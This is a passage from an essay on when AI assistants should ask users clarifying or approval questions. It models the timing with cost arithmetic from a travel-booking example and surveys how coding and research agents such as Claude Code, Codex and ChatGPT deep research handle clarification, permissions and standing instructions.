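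Waiting helps most with matters of taste, provided the assistant keeps w small by postponing the bookings that depend on the answer. If it can't postpone them because the good hotels are filling up, it should ask about sample flights at breakfast, treat the reply as provisional, and check it with the user at noon. If the user will be out of reach all day, the assistant has to rely on the provisional answer.

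It is usually worth asking the user about a familiar choice once. After that, the assistant can look up the answer, and asking again is useful only if something has changed. The exception is a familiar choice that is unlikely to come up. If the answer would be equally accurate either way, waiting is better when q is less than b/(c + w), which is about 0.13 with the earlier costs and 50p of rework. For example, the user knows which car-hire firm she avoids, but there's no reason to ask her in advance if the family will probably take the tram.

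For temptations, asking early is more accurate. If the earlier figures are swapped, so that pE is 0.9 and pL is 0.7, and rework costs 50p, asking early is worth £2.50 and asking late £1.65. This holds only if the early answer is a commitment she would stand by.

When a step can't be undone, a small improvement in accuracy can justify an interruption. Suppose the breakfast instruction is right 97 per cent of the time, and checking with her raises this to 99 per cent. If a mistake wastes a £910 ticket, checking saves £18.20 on average and costs about £1. If she could cancel for £5, checking would save only 10p on average, so the assistant should book without checking. Checks like this work only if they are rare enough that she reads them.

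A choice can be of more than one kind. The £480 night flight, for example, is both tempting and impossible to cancel. If the user decided in March to avoid late landings and then asks at noon to book that flight, the assistant should at least remind her of her rule before it pays.

### What coding and research assistants do now

Developers of coding agents have mostly settled on a time between the two extremes, after the agent has explored the code and before it changes anything. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, where the agent explores the code and asks questions before it proposes a plan. OpenAI's *Best practices* page for its coding agent, Codex, recommends a similar mode for complex or ambiguous tasks. It also suggests that users with only a rough idea of what they want ask Codex to interview them first. Google's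 *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes an agent that can pause its research to present options or ask for missing information.

This timing fits the model. Exploring takes the agent a while but requires little of the user's time. When it asks, it knows which choices have arisen, so q is close to 1 for its remaining questions. It can describe actual options, and it hasn't yet built anything that an answer could undo. The Lisbon assistant could likewise search for fares while the user finishes her coffee, then show her the 6:10 and the 11:30 before she leaves for her meeting. Her answers would be as accurate as answers to situated questions, and she could conveniently give them in one batch. The assistant would miss only choices that arise afterwards, such as a night flight that appears at eleven.

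In Claude Code, the agent can ask up to four questions at once, each with two to four options. An application can have the agent attach a preview to each option when a visual comparison would help, as with page layouts. Anthropic suggests that applications add an "Other" box, because the agent's options won't always include what the user wants. This format encourages concrete questions, but the agent could still ask an abstract one, such as "price or comfort?"

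Anthropic developed its agent's question tool by trial and error. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that users seemed to take too long to answer questions in plain text. The developers first tried attaching questions to the finished plan, but this confused the model because a user's answers could contradict the plan. Next they had the model write its questions in a fixed text format, but it often added sentences or dropped options. Finally, they gave it a separate tool for asking. The model can use the tool at any point, though its instructions encourage this mainly in plan mode. The agent stops until the user answers, which protects against guesses but can cause long delays. For people who may take hours to reply, the documentation describes a way to shut the process down and resume it later.

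These products handle permission differently from clarification, in a way closer to the rule for irreversible steps. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard setting in which Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before changing anything outside the folder or using the network. This boundary only roughly matches irreversibility, since an agent can do lasting damage inside the folder and harmless things outside it. Claude Code also lets a user extend an approval to future matching actions, which turns an answer about one case into a standing rule.

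Coding agents use files of standing instructions for familiar choices. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes one called AGENTS.md, where a programmer records how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and what not to do. The manual advises starting with the basics and adding a rule only after noticing the same mistake more than once. This is sensible because a programmer who has seen a mistake twice knows what she is ruling out, and she avoids early questions about choices that never come up.

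Research assistants rely more on early answers. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before it starts, and that it proposes a plan the user can edit. During the research, the user can follow its progress and interrupt to change the focus or the sources. The page describes no questions from ChatGPT at that stage, so if the research turns up an unexpected choice, the user has to notice it herself. For example, someone who asks for a report on family holidays in Portugal knows at the start how long it should be, but may not know she would like a chapter on the Azores until the assistant comes across them.

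Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests 13 per cent of the time and to get approval before acting 11 per cent of the time. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, which suggests that an assistant could check before every such step without asking often. Claude sorted the stops and actions into these categories, and about half of the sampled actions were in software, where people can undo most things.

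These counts don't show whether the questions came at the right time. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that plan mode may affect the figures. A developer could find out more by recording whether each answer changed what the agent did next and how much work the answer undid. Where an agent had asked about the same choice earlier, the developer could also record how often the two answers differed. These records would provide estimates of w, d and the question's value to replace some of the invented figures.
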